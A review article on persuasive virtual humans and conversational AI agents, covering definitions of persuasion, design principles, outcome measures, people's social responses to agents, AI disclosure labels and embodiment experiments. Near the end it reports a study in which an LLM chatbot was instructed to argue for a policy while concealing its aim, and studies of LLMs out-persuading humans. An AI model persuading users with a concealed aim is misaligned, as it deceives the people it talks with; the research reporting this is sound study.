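# Persuasive virtual humans: what makes artificial agents change people's attitudes and behaviour

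## What persuasive virtual humans are and how persuasion is measured

A persuasive virtual human is a computer-generated character that talks with people to change what they think, intend or do. Many work in health, where they coach people to exercise, explain medical documents or encourage breastfeeding. *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change* (Hunter, 2016) gives an example of the kind of conversation they hold. The program suggests an exercise class to improve the user's health, and the user replies that exercise classes are boring. The program proposes indoor climbing instead, but the user objects to the price. The program then asks whether the user works. The user says no, so the program mentions that the local sports centre runs a free climbing course for people registered as unemployed, and the user agrees to try it.

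Hunter wrote this exchange for an app with no animated character, in which the user picks each reply from a menu. Early virtual humans for health worked similarly. Chattopadhyay (2020), in *Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems*, reviewed 53 articles on 33 systems and found that most of the simpler health coaches shared one design. Writers script fragments of dialogue, a program strings them together, and an animated figure speaks them in a synthetic voice. The figure raises its eyebrows for emphasis, looks away to signal whose turn it is to speak, and shifts posture when the topic changes. The user answers by touching one of a few options on the screen.

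### Kinds of agent

Chattopadhyay reserves the term virtual human for characters that look human, simulate face-to-face conversation and run on algorithms. A text chatbot or a smart speaker can converse but has no visible body. In older experiments, an avatar is a figure whose words and movements are chosen by a person. Recent papers use "avatar" for any visible figure. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), for example, use it in *Whale You Go Green?* for a talking beluga whale whose words come from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that generates replies. The whale is an embodied agent because it has a visible body, but it doesn't look human, so it isn't a virtual human by Chattopadhyay's definition.

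A social robot has a physical body in the same room as the user. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) discusses robots and on-screen agents together because both give social cues that encourage people to attribute intentions to them. In older experiments, a hidden person often operated the robot, a setup called Wizard of Oz. Such a robot is closer to an avatar in the older sense than to an agent, whatever participants believe about it.

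### What counts as persuasion

In *Persuasive Computers*, the Stanford researcher BJ Fogg (1998) gave the field its first working definition of persuasion, as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think about something. An attempt requires an intention, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas doesn't persuade them. On Fogg's view, computers have no intentions either, so a computer is persuasive only if it inherits an intention from a person. That person may be the maker (endogenous intent), someone who gives the technology to somebody else (exogenous), or the user (autogenous), as when a dieter buys a calorie counter. A software firm, a hospital and a patient may have different intentions for the same health coach.

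Intent also separates persuading from informing. IEEE's *Persuasive Systems* describes a persuasive system as one whose designer intends to move users towards a predetermined outcome. A timetable of exercise classes only informs, whereas Hunter's program selects, from all the facts it could mention, the one that answers the user's objection. Hunter treats this selectivity as a mark of persuasion in general.

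Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, adds the condition that persuasion uses neither coercion nor deception. Coercion implies force, so an app that locked a user's phone until they had walked 5,000 steps would be coercive even if the walk was good for them. Nudging differs from both persuasion and coercion. A nudge changes how the options are laid out but leaves them all open, and it need not give a reason, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. An agent can persuade and nudge at the same time by arguing for a morning walk and placing "yes, tomorrow" at the top of the reply menu.

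The clause about deception is often repeated but not universally accepted. Hunter defines persuasion without it and says that an argument may be inconsistent, irrational or untrue and still persuade, though it may also backfire or raise ethical problems. The disagreement is partly about words, since Fogg's later definition describes what a designer ought to build, while Hunter's covers whatever changes minds. A system that its makers call persuasive in Fogg's sense could still deceive its users, and deciding when such influence becomes manipulation is as much a matter of ethics as of definition.

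### From captology to language models

Fogg named the study of computers as persuasive technologies "captology", and a group at a 1997 conference on human-computer interaction adopted the name. Fogg held that computers can persuade in three roles. As a tool, a computer makes a behaviour easier or gives useful information, like a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's heart rate leaves a set zone. As a medium, it provides an experience, like a museum exhibit where visitors made hypothetical sexual choices and saw how these changed their chances of contracting HIV. As a social actor, it forms something like a relationship with the user. Fogg's example was an early version of the health coach, a children's CD-ROM character called HB who urged users to eat more fruit and vegetables and praised them when they did.

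This scheme did not tell a programmer what to build. In *Persuasive Systems Design* (2009), the Finnish researchers Harri Oinas-Kukkonen and Marja Harjumaa tried to provide that guidance with a model of the same name. They first ask the designer to analyse who intends what, in which situation and by what strategy, and then offer 28 principles in four groups of seven.

| Group | Principles | Example |
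|---|---|---|
| Primary task support | Reduction, tunnelling, tailoring, personalisation, self-monitoring, simulation, rehearsal | A phone shows the day's step count |
| Dialogue support | Praise, rewards, reminders, suggestion, similarity, liking, social role | An app proposes fruit in place of sweets at snack time |
| System credibility support | Trustworthiness, expertise, surface credibility, real-world feel, authority, third-party endorsements, verifiability | A website quotes a government health office |
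| Social support | Social learning, social comparison, normative influence, social facilitation, cooperation, competition, recognition | A website names the "stopper of the month" |

Reduction means breaking a complex behaviour into simple tasks, and tunnelling means leading the user through a process step by step. A virtual human draws most obviously on the dialogue group, since a character that plays a coach or a nurse applies the "social role" principle. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa reject surveillance and conditioning, which Fogg had listed, because both tend to work covertly, and they require that a system's purpose stay open to the user at every step. They describe their article as conceptual, and it reports no experiment showing that each of the 28 principles changes people's attitudes or behaviour, so the list is best read as a set of principles to test.

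Oinas-Kukkonen also introduced the term "behaviour change support system". *Is Two Better than One?* (Kantharaju, De Franco and colleagues, 2018) uses it for systems that openly help people to change their behaviour. The definition covers forming, altering or reinforcing attitudes and behaviours, as well as single acts of compliance, all without coercion or deception.

Before LLMs, people wrote every sentence an agent could speak. In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) point out that nobody can fully predict what an LLM-based agent will say, so designers steer it indirectly, through its training and the instructions and facts they supply. Vonschallen and colleagues divide the agent's knowledge into knowledge about itself (its role and personality), about the user and about the situation.

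With a scripted coach, all users in a group hear the same arguments, and a researcher can swap one argument for another. With an LLM, each user hears something different, so the researcher compares sets of instructions. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn gave every version of their agent the same facts about packaging and recycling, but varied the persona and the framing of those facts. LLM agents also fit Fogg's test of intent slightly less well, because the designer still means to persuade but no person chose the particular argument each user heard.

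### Two routes and three appeals

To explain why a message works, researchers most often use the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who take the central route weigh the arguments, while those who take the peripheral route rely on cues such as an attractive speaker, the number of arguments or other people's agreement. People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to think the matter through, and otherwise take the peripheral one. Vonschallen and colleagues add that attitudes formed on the peripheral route tend to be temporary and easier to change.

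Suppose a virtual doctor in a white coat recommends a daily walk. A user with high blood pressure and ten free minutes may ask how walking would help, and a weak answer won't persuade them. A user in a hurry may agree because of the coat. Both might give the same answer on a questionnaire that afternoon, but the elaboration likelihood model predicts that the first user is more likely to hold the same view a month later. An experimenter can test which route people are taking by varying the quality of the arguments, because people who weigh the arguments should respond much more to strong ones than to weak ones.

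Psychologists dispute how separate the two routes are. In a rival theory, the heuristic-systematic model, careful and shortcut thinking are also distinct but can happen at the same time. In another, the unimodel, there is a single process of reasoning, and a cue is one more piece of evidence. The dispute is hard to settle because deferring to a doctor in a white coat can be a lazy shortcut or a sensible inference about who knows more.

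Aristotle's older terms describe the message rather than the listener's thinking. Ethos appeals to the speaker's character and authority, pathos to emotion, and logos to reason and evidence. Kantharaju and colleagues wrote lines of each kind for agents that recommend films. For ethos, the agent says a newspaper's critic gave a comedy the highest rating ever. For pathos, it says it was "a wreck by the end of this film". For logos, it lists what the film offers, such as suspense and drama.

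The three appeals are harder to separate than to define. When the researchers showed draft lines to two specialists in argumentation, one found more than one appeal in some of them, and the researchers had to simplify the lines. The appeals also don't correspond exactly to the two routes. Logos depends on the listener following the argument, but three weak reasons can impress an inattentive listener just because there are three of them.

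### The ladder of outcomes

"The agent persuaded people" can refer to at least five different measurements, which run from the easiest to collect to the hardest.

The lowest level of measurement is perceived persuasiveness, or how persuasive people say an agent or message was. For years, researchers mostly made up their own questions to measure it. Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019), in *Can I Influence You?*, collected 60 items from 15 papers and found that few of those papers reported any check that the questions worked. They then built a scale from 249 ratings of healthy-eating messages and tested it on 573 ratings of messages about email security. They kept nine items in three groups. The effectiveness items cover change in oneself ("This message causes me to make some changes in my behavior"), the quality items cover whether the message is accurate, trustworthy and true, and the capability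 items cover its potential to influence or inspire users in general.

Three other questionnaires recur in this research:

- The Perceived Persuasiveness Questionnaire has 21 questions and rates a whole system, including its looks, its credibility and whether the user means to keep using it.
- The Persuasive Discourse Inventory has people score a message for ethos, pathos and logos on 17 pairs of opposites, such as "not logical / logical".
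- The Susceptibility to Persuasive Strategies Scale measures the person and not the message. As *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* describes it, its 26 items cover six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocity, commitment, liking, scarcity, consensus and authority. One item reads "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures".

The next measure is attitude, which Conner and Norman (2025) define in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* as an overall evaluation of something. Researchers usually measure it on a scale from bad to good. Attitude change is the rating after the conversation minus the rating before it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an experiment on eating habits, recorded both this difference and perceived persuasiveness.

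Intention, a decision to act, is the level above attitude. An intention can be about a goal ("I intend to get fit") or a behaviour ("I intend to exercise five times a week"). Intentions about behaviour matter more here because a researcher can later check whether the person carried them out.

The fourth rung is a choice made in the laboratory or on a screen. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn showed people four pairs of groceries at equal prices, where one item in each pair had less packaging, and counted how often they chose that item. Participants did not pay for or receive the groceries.

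The top level is behaviour in daily life, such as steps walked, meals eaten or purchases made. Thomas and colleagues explain why so few studies measure it. Food diaries are a burden to keep and often unreliable. Outside events also interfere, as when the weather affects whether people cycle to work. And it may be unfair to withhold a helpful message from some students to see how much worse they do.

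Attitudes and intentions only partly predict behaviour. Conner and Norman bring together meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and report that attitudes correlate with later behaviour at .30 across 426 studies and intentions at .42 across 465. Squaring these correlations shows that about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour is associated with attitudes and about 18 per cent with intentions. In experiments, a medium-sized change in attitude or intention yields only a small change in behaviour.

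*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), however, compares results within 317 studies and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A researcher who measures attitudes can therefore get a fair idea of which of two messages works better, but will probably overestimate how much either one changes behaviour.

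Attitudes also do not always change before behaviour. In the packaging experiment, all four agents with a face and a voice led people to pick more low-packaging products than a group that met no agent, but only the whale clearly improved general attitudes to the environment. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa allow that attitudes can follow behaviour, as when a law changes what people do.

A single pooled figure can hide differences between kinds of outcome. Chattopadhyay combined 44 main outcomes from 26 health studies and found that virtual humans outperformed the control conditions by about a sixth of a standard deviation (.166, 95 per cent confidence interval .039 to .292). The pool mixes attitudes with measures of health and wellbeing, so the average doesn't measure the effect on any one kind of outcome.

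### When users praise one agent and another moves them more

The finding that attitudes rank messages well does not cover ratings of how effective people find a message. The usual evidence for those ratings is a correlation. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pools 40 cases and reports a correlation of .41 between these ratings and people's attitudes. This does not mean that the agent with the higher ratings must be the more persuasive one, as an invented example shows.

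Two agents each talk to four people about walking to work. Each person rates their willingness to walk, from 1 to 10, before and after the conversation, then rates how persuasive the agent was, from 1 to 7. Four more people give the same two willingness ratings without talking to an agent.

| Group | Perceived persuasiveness | Mean | Change in willingness | Mean | Mean change beyond the no-agent group |
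|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| No agent | none | none | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | none |

Within each group, the people who found their agent more persuasive also changed more. Across all eight users the correlation is .82, twice the figure in the meta-analysis. Yet users prefer agent A, while agent B changes them more. The correlation reflects differences between people, since somebody who is easily swayed tends to score high on both measures, whichever agent they meet. A designer choosing between A and B needs to compare the average change in each group.

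In the film experiment by Kantharaju and colleagues, the arrangement that people called most persuasive was not the one that raised their ratings most, although the differences between the arrangements were not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that people can think a message is sound without expecting to act on it. In the healthy-eating study by Thomas and colleagues, a message that cited a nutritionist scored highest of five for quality, at 5.45 out of 7, but second lowest for effectiveness, at 3.56.

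### Why a control group is needed

The last row of the invented table, which shows the change that happened without any agent, matters as much as the other two. Agent B's raw average is one and a half times agent A's, but after subtracting the change that happened without an agent from both, B's effect is three times A's.

Shifts of this kind are large in practice. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to six groups. The 95 people in one group had no conversation. They filled in the questionnaire and chose their groceries, then did both again. The second time, they picked on average 0.57 more low-packaging products out of four, and their environmental attitudes rose by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who talked with a text chatbot for at least five minutes picked 0.62 more products, but after adjustment for starting scores and personal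 characteristics, the chatbot's advantage over no conversation was 0.002 products. People who talked with the whale picked 1.00 more, and the adjusted advantage was 0.49.

People's attitudes and behaviour can change even when they meet no agent. They learn from the first round of questions what the study is about, and by the second they are looking at the packaging. Some may remember a rule they settled on earlier. An unusually low first rating also tends to be followed by a higher one by chance, which is a risk wherever researchers, as in the film experiment, argue for whichever option a person has just rated lowest. In longer studies the season matters too, since people who start using a walking coach in February will walk more by May. Random assignment spreads these influences evenly across the groups, so subtracting one group's change from another's removes them.

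Comparison with a group that had no agent cannot rule out that people chose products to please the researchers. After five minutes discussing packaging, people can guess which products the researchers hope they will pick, and some will pick them for that reason. A second comparison group can address this by having a conversation on the same topic with the same facts. In the packaging experiment, this group used a text chatbot. Its members had as much opportunity to guess the aim as anyone else, and they chose no differently from people who had no conversation.

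## Whether people respond to an artificial agent as they do to a person

A social response is a reaction to an agent that follows the habits people have with one another, such as being polite, confiding in someone who has confided in them or trying to make a good impression. The early evidence came from ordinary desktop computers with no face. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) reviews much of it. People rated a computer's performance more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when another computer asked, much as they might spare a colleague's feelings. They told a computer more intimate things if it had first disclosed something about itself. They also rated a computer more highly if it complimented them, even when they knew the compliments were random.

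People react to visible characters in similar ways to how they react to a person. In one experiment, people could choose to watch a documentary about Einstein, a James Bond film or the day's television listings. They were more likely to pick the documentary when an on-screen character asked for their choice than when the request came as text or speech alone.

Praise, liking and the role of coach can help an agent persuade only if people react to them as they would with a person. Such a social response doesn't guarantee persuasion, since a user can be polite to a virtual coach and still ignore its advice. Two theories disagree about whether the response depends on what the user believes the agent to be.

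### Social habits or a threshold of realism

Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon developed the account known as "computers are social actors". Its argument has four steps:

1. The human brain evolved when only people behaved socially, so it developed automatic responses to anything that does.
2. A few cues are enough to trigger these responses: natural language, replies that depend on what the user has said, and a role that people normally fill, such as teacher.
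3. The responses run without reflection. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call this applying social rules "mindlessly". Participants in these studies denied treating computers socially and said that doing so would be inappropriate.
4. An agent and a person who give the same cues should therefore get the same response, whatever the user believes about who is in control.

One objection is that people are really responding to the programmer. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave everyone the same session with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If users always had the programmer in mind, what they were told should make no difference. Von der Pütten and colleagues think Nass's work has answered the objection.

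Nass and Moon also suggested that computers with more human characteristics are more likely to elicit social behaviour. In this revised version of their account, what people believe about the agent still makes no difference, but an agent that nods and looks at the user should get a stronger response than one that stares.

In their threshold model of social influence, Jim Blascovich and colleagues instead hold that people respond socially when they feel they are having a meaningful exchange with someone. This feeling comes from believing that a person controls the figure and from the figure behaving realistically. A lot of one can make up for a lack of the other, but together they must pass a threshold. A crude cartoon can therefore influence a user who believes a colleague is controlling it, but not one who knows it is software. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs.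 human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as applying to deliberate responses, not to automatic, low-level ones.

An experiment that varies both belief and realism can separate the theories, because they predict different patterns across its four groups.

| Account | Believed person, realistic | Believed person, unrealistic | Known computer, realistic | Known computer, unrealistic |
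|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social actors, original | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Social actors, revised | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Threshold model | Strong | Strong | Strong if realistic enough | Weak or absent |

The threshold model predicts a statistical interaction in which realism should matter a great deal when people know they are dealing with a computer, and little when they think they are dealing with a person. The model is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how realistic an agent must be to reach the threshold. If even the "unrealistic" agent reaches it, all four groups should respond alike, as the original social-actors account predicts. A finding that belief makes no difference therefore counts against the threshold model only if the unrealistic agent fell below the threshold.

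### Experiments that change only the belief

Much of the early work had no human comparison group, so it showed that people are polite to computers but not that they are as polite to them as to people. The cleanest way to make the comparison is to give everyone the same program and tell half of them that a person is controlling it. In these experiments, "avatar" has its older meaning of a figure controlled by a person. Nowak and Fox (2018), in *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication*, point out that there is no clear line between human and computer control, since a person who moves an avatar relies on software to animate it. The experiments therefore test the effect of what users believe about who is in control, however much the person or the software actually controls.

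Guadagno, Blascovich, Bailenson and McCall (2007), in *Virtual humans and persuasion*, varied both whether participants believed a figure was an avatar or an agent and how realistically it behaved. According to von der Pütten and colleagues, participants felt more social presence when they believed the figure was an avatar, and also when it behaved realistically. But realism mattered no more for the agent than for the avatar, so Blascovich's own group had found that belief matters without finding the interaction that distinguishes the threshold model. These effects were on social presence, which is a different outcome from attitude change.

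Von der Pütten and colleagues then ran the full two-by-two design with 83 adults in Los Angeles. Everyone faced the same animated woman on a screen, who asked three increasingly personal questions, the last about the biggest disappointment of their life. The experimenters told half the participants that the figure copied the head movements of another participant in another room, and told the other half that it was a software program. For half of each group, the figure nodded while the participant spoke and again at the end of each answer. For the rest, it breathed, blinked and shifted posture but did not react to what they said.

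Whether the figure nodded affected people more than whether they thought they were talking to software. People said almost twice as much to the figure that nodded as to the one that didn't (an average of 226 words against 119), and felt more strongly that they and the figure were aware of each other. They also rated it as weaker and more naive, perhaps because it nodded at everything. The only effect of belief was that people who thought they were talking to software felt more scared or ashamed afterwards. Belief and nodding did not interact on any measure.

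Von der Pütten and colleagues conclude that the revised social-actors account fits best and that the threshold model fails, but the second conclusion is too strong. With about 41 people on each side of a comparison, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of around 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller effects of belief. The researchers also tested about 20 measures, and at the usual level of significance about one of those would be expected to show a difference by chance. This weakens the evidence for the single effect of belief and, to a lesser degree, for the three effects of nodding. Even the figure that never nodded spoke in a recorded human voice, which may have been realistic enough to meet the model's threshold. The experiment also measured social response rather than persuasion, because the figure never argued for anything.

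Other experiments found that believing an agent was human affected some measures but not others. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) had people answer a computer-presented interviewer that used recorded speech. Those who believed the interviewer was human smiled more and filled more of their silences, but they rated the interviewer no differently. Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth (2003) had people perform a task in front of a virtual figure. When the task was unpractised, people did worse if they believed the figure was a person, as they do in front of a real audience, but not if they believed it was a program. When the task was well practised, the researchers found no matching benefit from an audience. Okita, Bailenson and Schwartz, in *Learning from Avatars and Agents in Virtual Reality Environments*, had people study a passage on how fever works and concluded that merely believing an exchange is social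 improves complex learning.

*Effects of Perceived Agency and Message Tone* (Lucas, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) tested a virtual fitness trainer, a role close to that of a health coach. Participants exercised either with a live instructor over Skype or with a virtual human that they believed to be an agent or an avatar. They felt less rapport with the supposed agent than with the supposed avatar or the live instructor. With all three trainers, participants reported more rapport and more effort when the messages were encouraging, but their heart rates showed that they worked harder when the messages were negative. A researcher relying only on self-reports would have wrongly concluded that encouragement made people work harder.

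### What the pooled studies measure

Single experiments of this size can't settle whether belief has a modest effect, so researchers have combined their results. The meta-analysis *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) found that avatars had more social influence than agents. Zhou and colleagues object that it combined feelings, perceptions, task performance and bodily reactions into one measure of "social influence".

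Felnhofer, Knaust and colleagues (2023) later pooled 20 virtual reality studies with 911 participants and compared outcomes separately. Participants who believed a person controlled the virtual figure reported more social presence, by 0.65 standard deviations, and evaluated the figure more favourably, by 0.30, than those who believed a computer did. The analysis found no difference in behaviour. Felnhofer and colleagues take this to mean that deliberate responses depend on belief and automatic ones do not, which is close to the distinction in the threshold model. But Aharoni and Fridlund found that belief changed people's smiles but not their ratings, so this pattern doesn't hold in every study.

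Zhou and colleagues reviewed 162 studies and used data from 146 of them in their meta-analysis. Each study compared one person's responses to an agent and to a human partner who performed equally well. Negative numbers in the table mean people responded less strongly or favourably to the agent.

| What the studies measured | Difference in standard deviations | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
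| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Liking | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Trust that people reported | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Social alignment, including taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

People like agents less than they like other people and think them less competent, but rely on them about as much. Zhou and colleagues analysed 23 kinds of response, none of which is attitude change. The closest to compliance is social alignment, which includes taking advice but also copying a partner's movements and keeping a certain distance from them. The review therefore makes it plausible that agents persuade as well as people do, but does not test this directly.

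The gap in liking may also depend less on belief than it seems. In many of the studies, the agent looked different from the human partner. The gap in liking was 0.54 standard deviations where their appearance differed, but only 0.06, and no longer statistically significant, where it matched. The gap in perceived competence also shrank, from 0.61 to 0.17. People probably dislike agents partly because of how they look, which designers can change.

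The gap between how people respond to an agent and to a person is largest for prosocial behaviour. In tasks such as games where a player decides how much money to share with a partner, people give less to an agent than to a person. This would be a disadvantage for an agent that asked for something for itself, but a persuasive virtual human usually asks on behalf of the user or a third party, such as a charity.

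Chu, Looi and Liu studied persuasion more directly in *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers*. They pooled 46 experiments on virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products much as human influencers do. People had less favourable attitudes towards virtual influencers and their messages than towards human influencers and theirs, but the two kinds of influencer had similar results for intentions and actual behaviour. Human and virtual influencers also look different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of believing that an influencer is human.

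None of the studies in the review by Zhou and colleagues used generative AI. Most of the agents followed rules, used older machine learning or had a hidden human operator, and most participants interacted with them only once.

### When people learn that the agent is artificial

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether disclosing that a persuader is a chatbot affects donations of real money. The chatbot asked 790 online workers to give part of their two-dollar payment to Save the Children. It followed a fixed agenda of appeals, using sentences that people had written in earlier conversations. Half the participants saw the name "Jessie" beside every message, and the other half saw "Jessie (bot)". Overall, 45 per cent donated, compared with 54 per cent in an earlier study where people did the persuading.

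Labelling the chatbot as a bot hardly changed whether people thought it was human. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1 per cent thought they had talked to a human, slightly more than the 34.3 per cent among those who saw only "Jessie". Shi and colleagues therefore compared people by what they believed. Those who thought Jessie was human had about 55 per cent higher odds of donating, and personal questions such as "Do you have kids?" also worked better on them. Among participants who believed the label they saw, "(bot)" lowered the odds of donating by about 40 per cent.

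These figures can't establish that disclosure reduces donations, though they are often read that way. The experimenters assigned the labels at random, but participants formed their own beliefs about whether they were talking to a person. Someone whose answers Jessie understood had more reason both to think Jessie was human and to donate. Restricting the analysis to people who believed the label doesn't help, because it compares the third of the "Jessie" group who took the program for a person with the nearly two thirds of the other group who recognised a bot. The same problem affects the finding that people who saw "Jessie" and suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. They may have resented the concealment or had the worst conversations.

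Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that randomly varied whether participants were told the source was an AI found that telling them so reduced persuasion little, if at all. In Boissin and colleagues (2025), discussing a conspiracy theory with an LLM reduced participants' belief in it by a similar amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

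Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran the most direct test of an AI label in live conversation. They had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk with an LLM chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points when a card before the chat and a banner throughout it said the content was AI-generated. The study ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it, so few had overlooked it.

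The label gave participants little new information, though, because 98 or 99 per cent of every group, including the one with no label, said that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The experiment shows that a label makes no difference when people already know they are talking to an AI, as they probably now do with most chatbots. It can't show what would happen with a user who believed the agent was a person. Boissin and colleagues come closer to that case because their participants differed in what they believed.

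These results are consistent both with the social-actors account, in which belief about who or what controls the agent makes no difference, and with people weighing the arguments, since good evidence is equally good from a person or a program. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares such explanations for conversations about conspiracy theories. Larger drops in belief in the theories were associated with factual argument and not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds out of social habit, at least on questions of fact.

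*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent can seem more human and yet persuade less. In one experiment, an LLM was made to write replies of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each, as the study's expert human debaters did. Participants rated this version 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it shifted their attitudes by 4.2 percentage points less than the unrestricted version. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and seeming more human did not make up for the lost information. In a separate experiment, an LLM raised donations to Save the Children from a one-pound bonus by 21.3 pence relative to a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. Jessie had done worse than human persuaders for the same charity in 2020, so artificial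 agents are not always less persuasive than people.

What users know about an agent can still change how far it persuades them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which stated the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its aim. The chatbot behaved as before, so its social cues were the same, but support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants also reported arguing back more in their minds. Since they learned about the aim and the order to conceal it at the same time, the experiment doesn't show which of the two made them resist.

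## Whether a body and a voice make an agent more persuasive than text

Many of the LLMs described so far changed people's minds without a face or a voice. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), typed conversations shifted the political opinions of adults in the United Kingdom, and between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. It is harder to say whether adding a body and a voice would make these agents more persuasive, because studies that compare embodied agents with text usually change several things at once.

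### The parts of embodiment

An embodied agent has a visible body or face, but many researchers use "embodiment" more broadly. Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, count the voice as part of it. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose body users could only hear. Four parts are worth separating:

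- The visible figure is the face or body on the screen, still or moving.
- The synthetic voice speaks the words that a text chatbot would show in writing.
- Spoken input means that the user talks to the agent instead of typing or choosing from a menu.
- Physical presence means that the agent has a body in the same room, as a robot does.

An agent can have a body, a voice or the ability to take spoken input without having all three. The early health coaches had a body and a voice but took no spoken input, while a smart speaker talks and listens but has no body.

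A figure might persuade by increasing social presence, the sense of being with another social being. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by Skalski and Tamborini (2007) in which social presence changed how people processed a message about blood pressure, which made them more inclined to have theirs tested. A figure may also hold the user's attention, and a distinctive one may be easier to remember in a shop weeks later. A voice adds tone, and it also sets the pace, so a listener can't skim as a reader can. Speaking to the agent may matter because people who explain aloud how they will cut down on packaging are rehearsing a choice they may soon face.

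A voice or a body can also make an agent less persuasive. Listeners can't reread a difficult sentence and have to ask the agent to repeat it. Speech takes longer than reading, so a talking agent may present fewer facts in the same time. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an LLM that made fewer checkable claims also persuaded less. A moving figure may distract people from the argument. According to the elaboration likelihood model, distracted people are less able to weigh what they hear, which should weaken strong arguments but may help weak ones.

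In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, scripted sounds of the agent's activity in the room made people feel more strongly that they shared a space with it, but lowered attention and other social measures. This seems to be mainly because the activities did not suit a conversation, much as it is rude to potter about while talking to somebody. Several participants suggested that the agent should move less.

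### An experiment with four talking figures

The strongest evidence that embodiment helps comes from the packaging experiment by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn. Four groups spoke with an on-screen figure: the beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and a sixth had no conversation. Everyone chose groceries before and after, picking between 0 and 4 low-packaging products each time. The last column of the table compares each group with the group that had no conversation, adjusting for starting scores and personal characteristics.

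| Group | People | Average rise in low-packaging choices | Adjusted difference from no conversation (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 97 | 1.00 | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) |
| Greta Thunberg likeness | 100 | 1.07 | 0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) |
| Emma Watson likeness | 94 | 0.89 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) |
| Unnamed woman | 95 | 0.94 | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) |
| Text chatbot | 95 | 0.62 | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) |
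| No conversation | 95 | 0.57 | none |

All four figures also outperformed the chatbot in direct comparisons and did not differ reliably from one another. The best test of embodiment compares the unnamed woman with the chatbot, because neither had a famous identity and both used parallel instructions and the same facts. People who talked with the woman chose on average 0.40 more low-packaging products than those who used the chatbot (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about one extra product for every two or three people.

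Even this comparison varies three parts of embodiment at once, as Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn acknowledge. People who met the woman saw a figure, heard a voice and spoke their answers, while chatbot users did none of these. The two agents also ran on different software, with an Anthropic model writing the chatbot's replies and a service from the voice company ElevenLabs running the spoken sessions. An automated classifier found prompts to reflect in 84 per cent of the chatbot's stretches of dialogue and 72 per cent of the woman's, so the agents probably also differed in what they said. Facial animation probably played little part, since the researchers describe the system's visual material as static.

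The advantage was also narrow. No agent reliably changed people's willingness to give part of a study bonus to a climate cause, with differences from the no-conversation group of −2.3 to +1.4 percentage points. Willingness to share climate information didn't change either, with no difference above 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The conversations had been about packaging, and people may have applied a rule they had just discussed to a task that called for it. If saying the rule aloud made people more likely to apply it, part of the effect came from their speaking and not from the agent's figure. On general environmental attitudes, people who met the whale scored 0.31 points higher than those who met the unnamed woman. Both agents had a figure and a voice, so that difference must come from the character and what it said.

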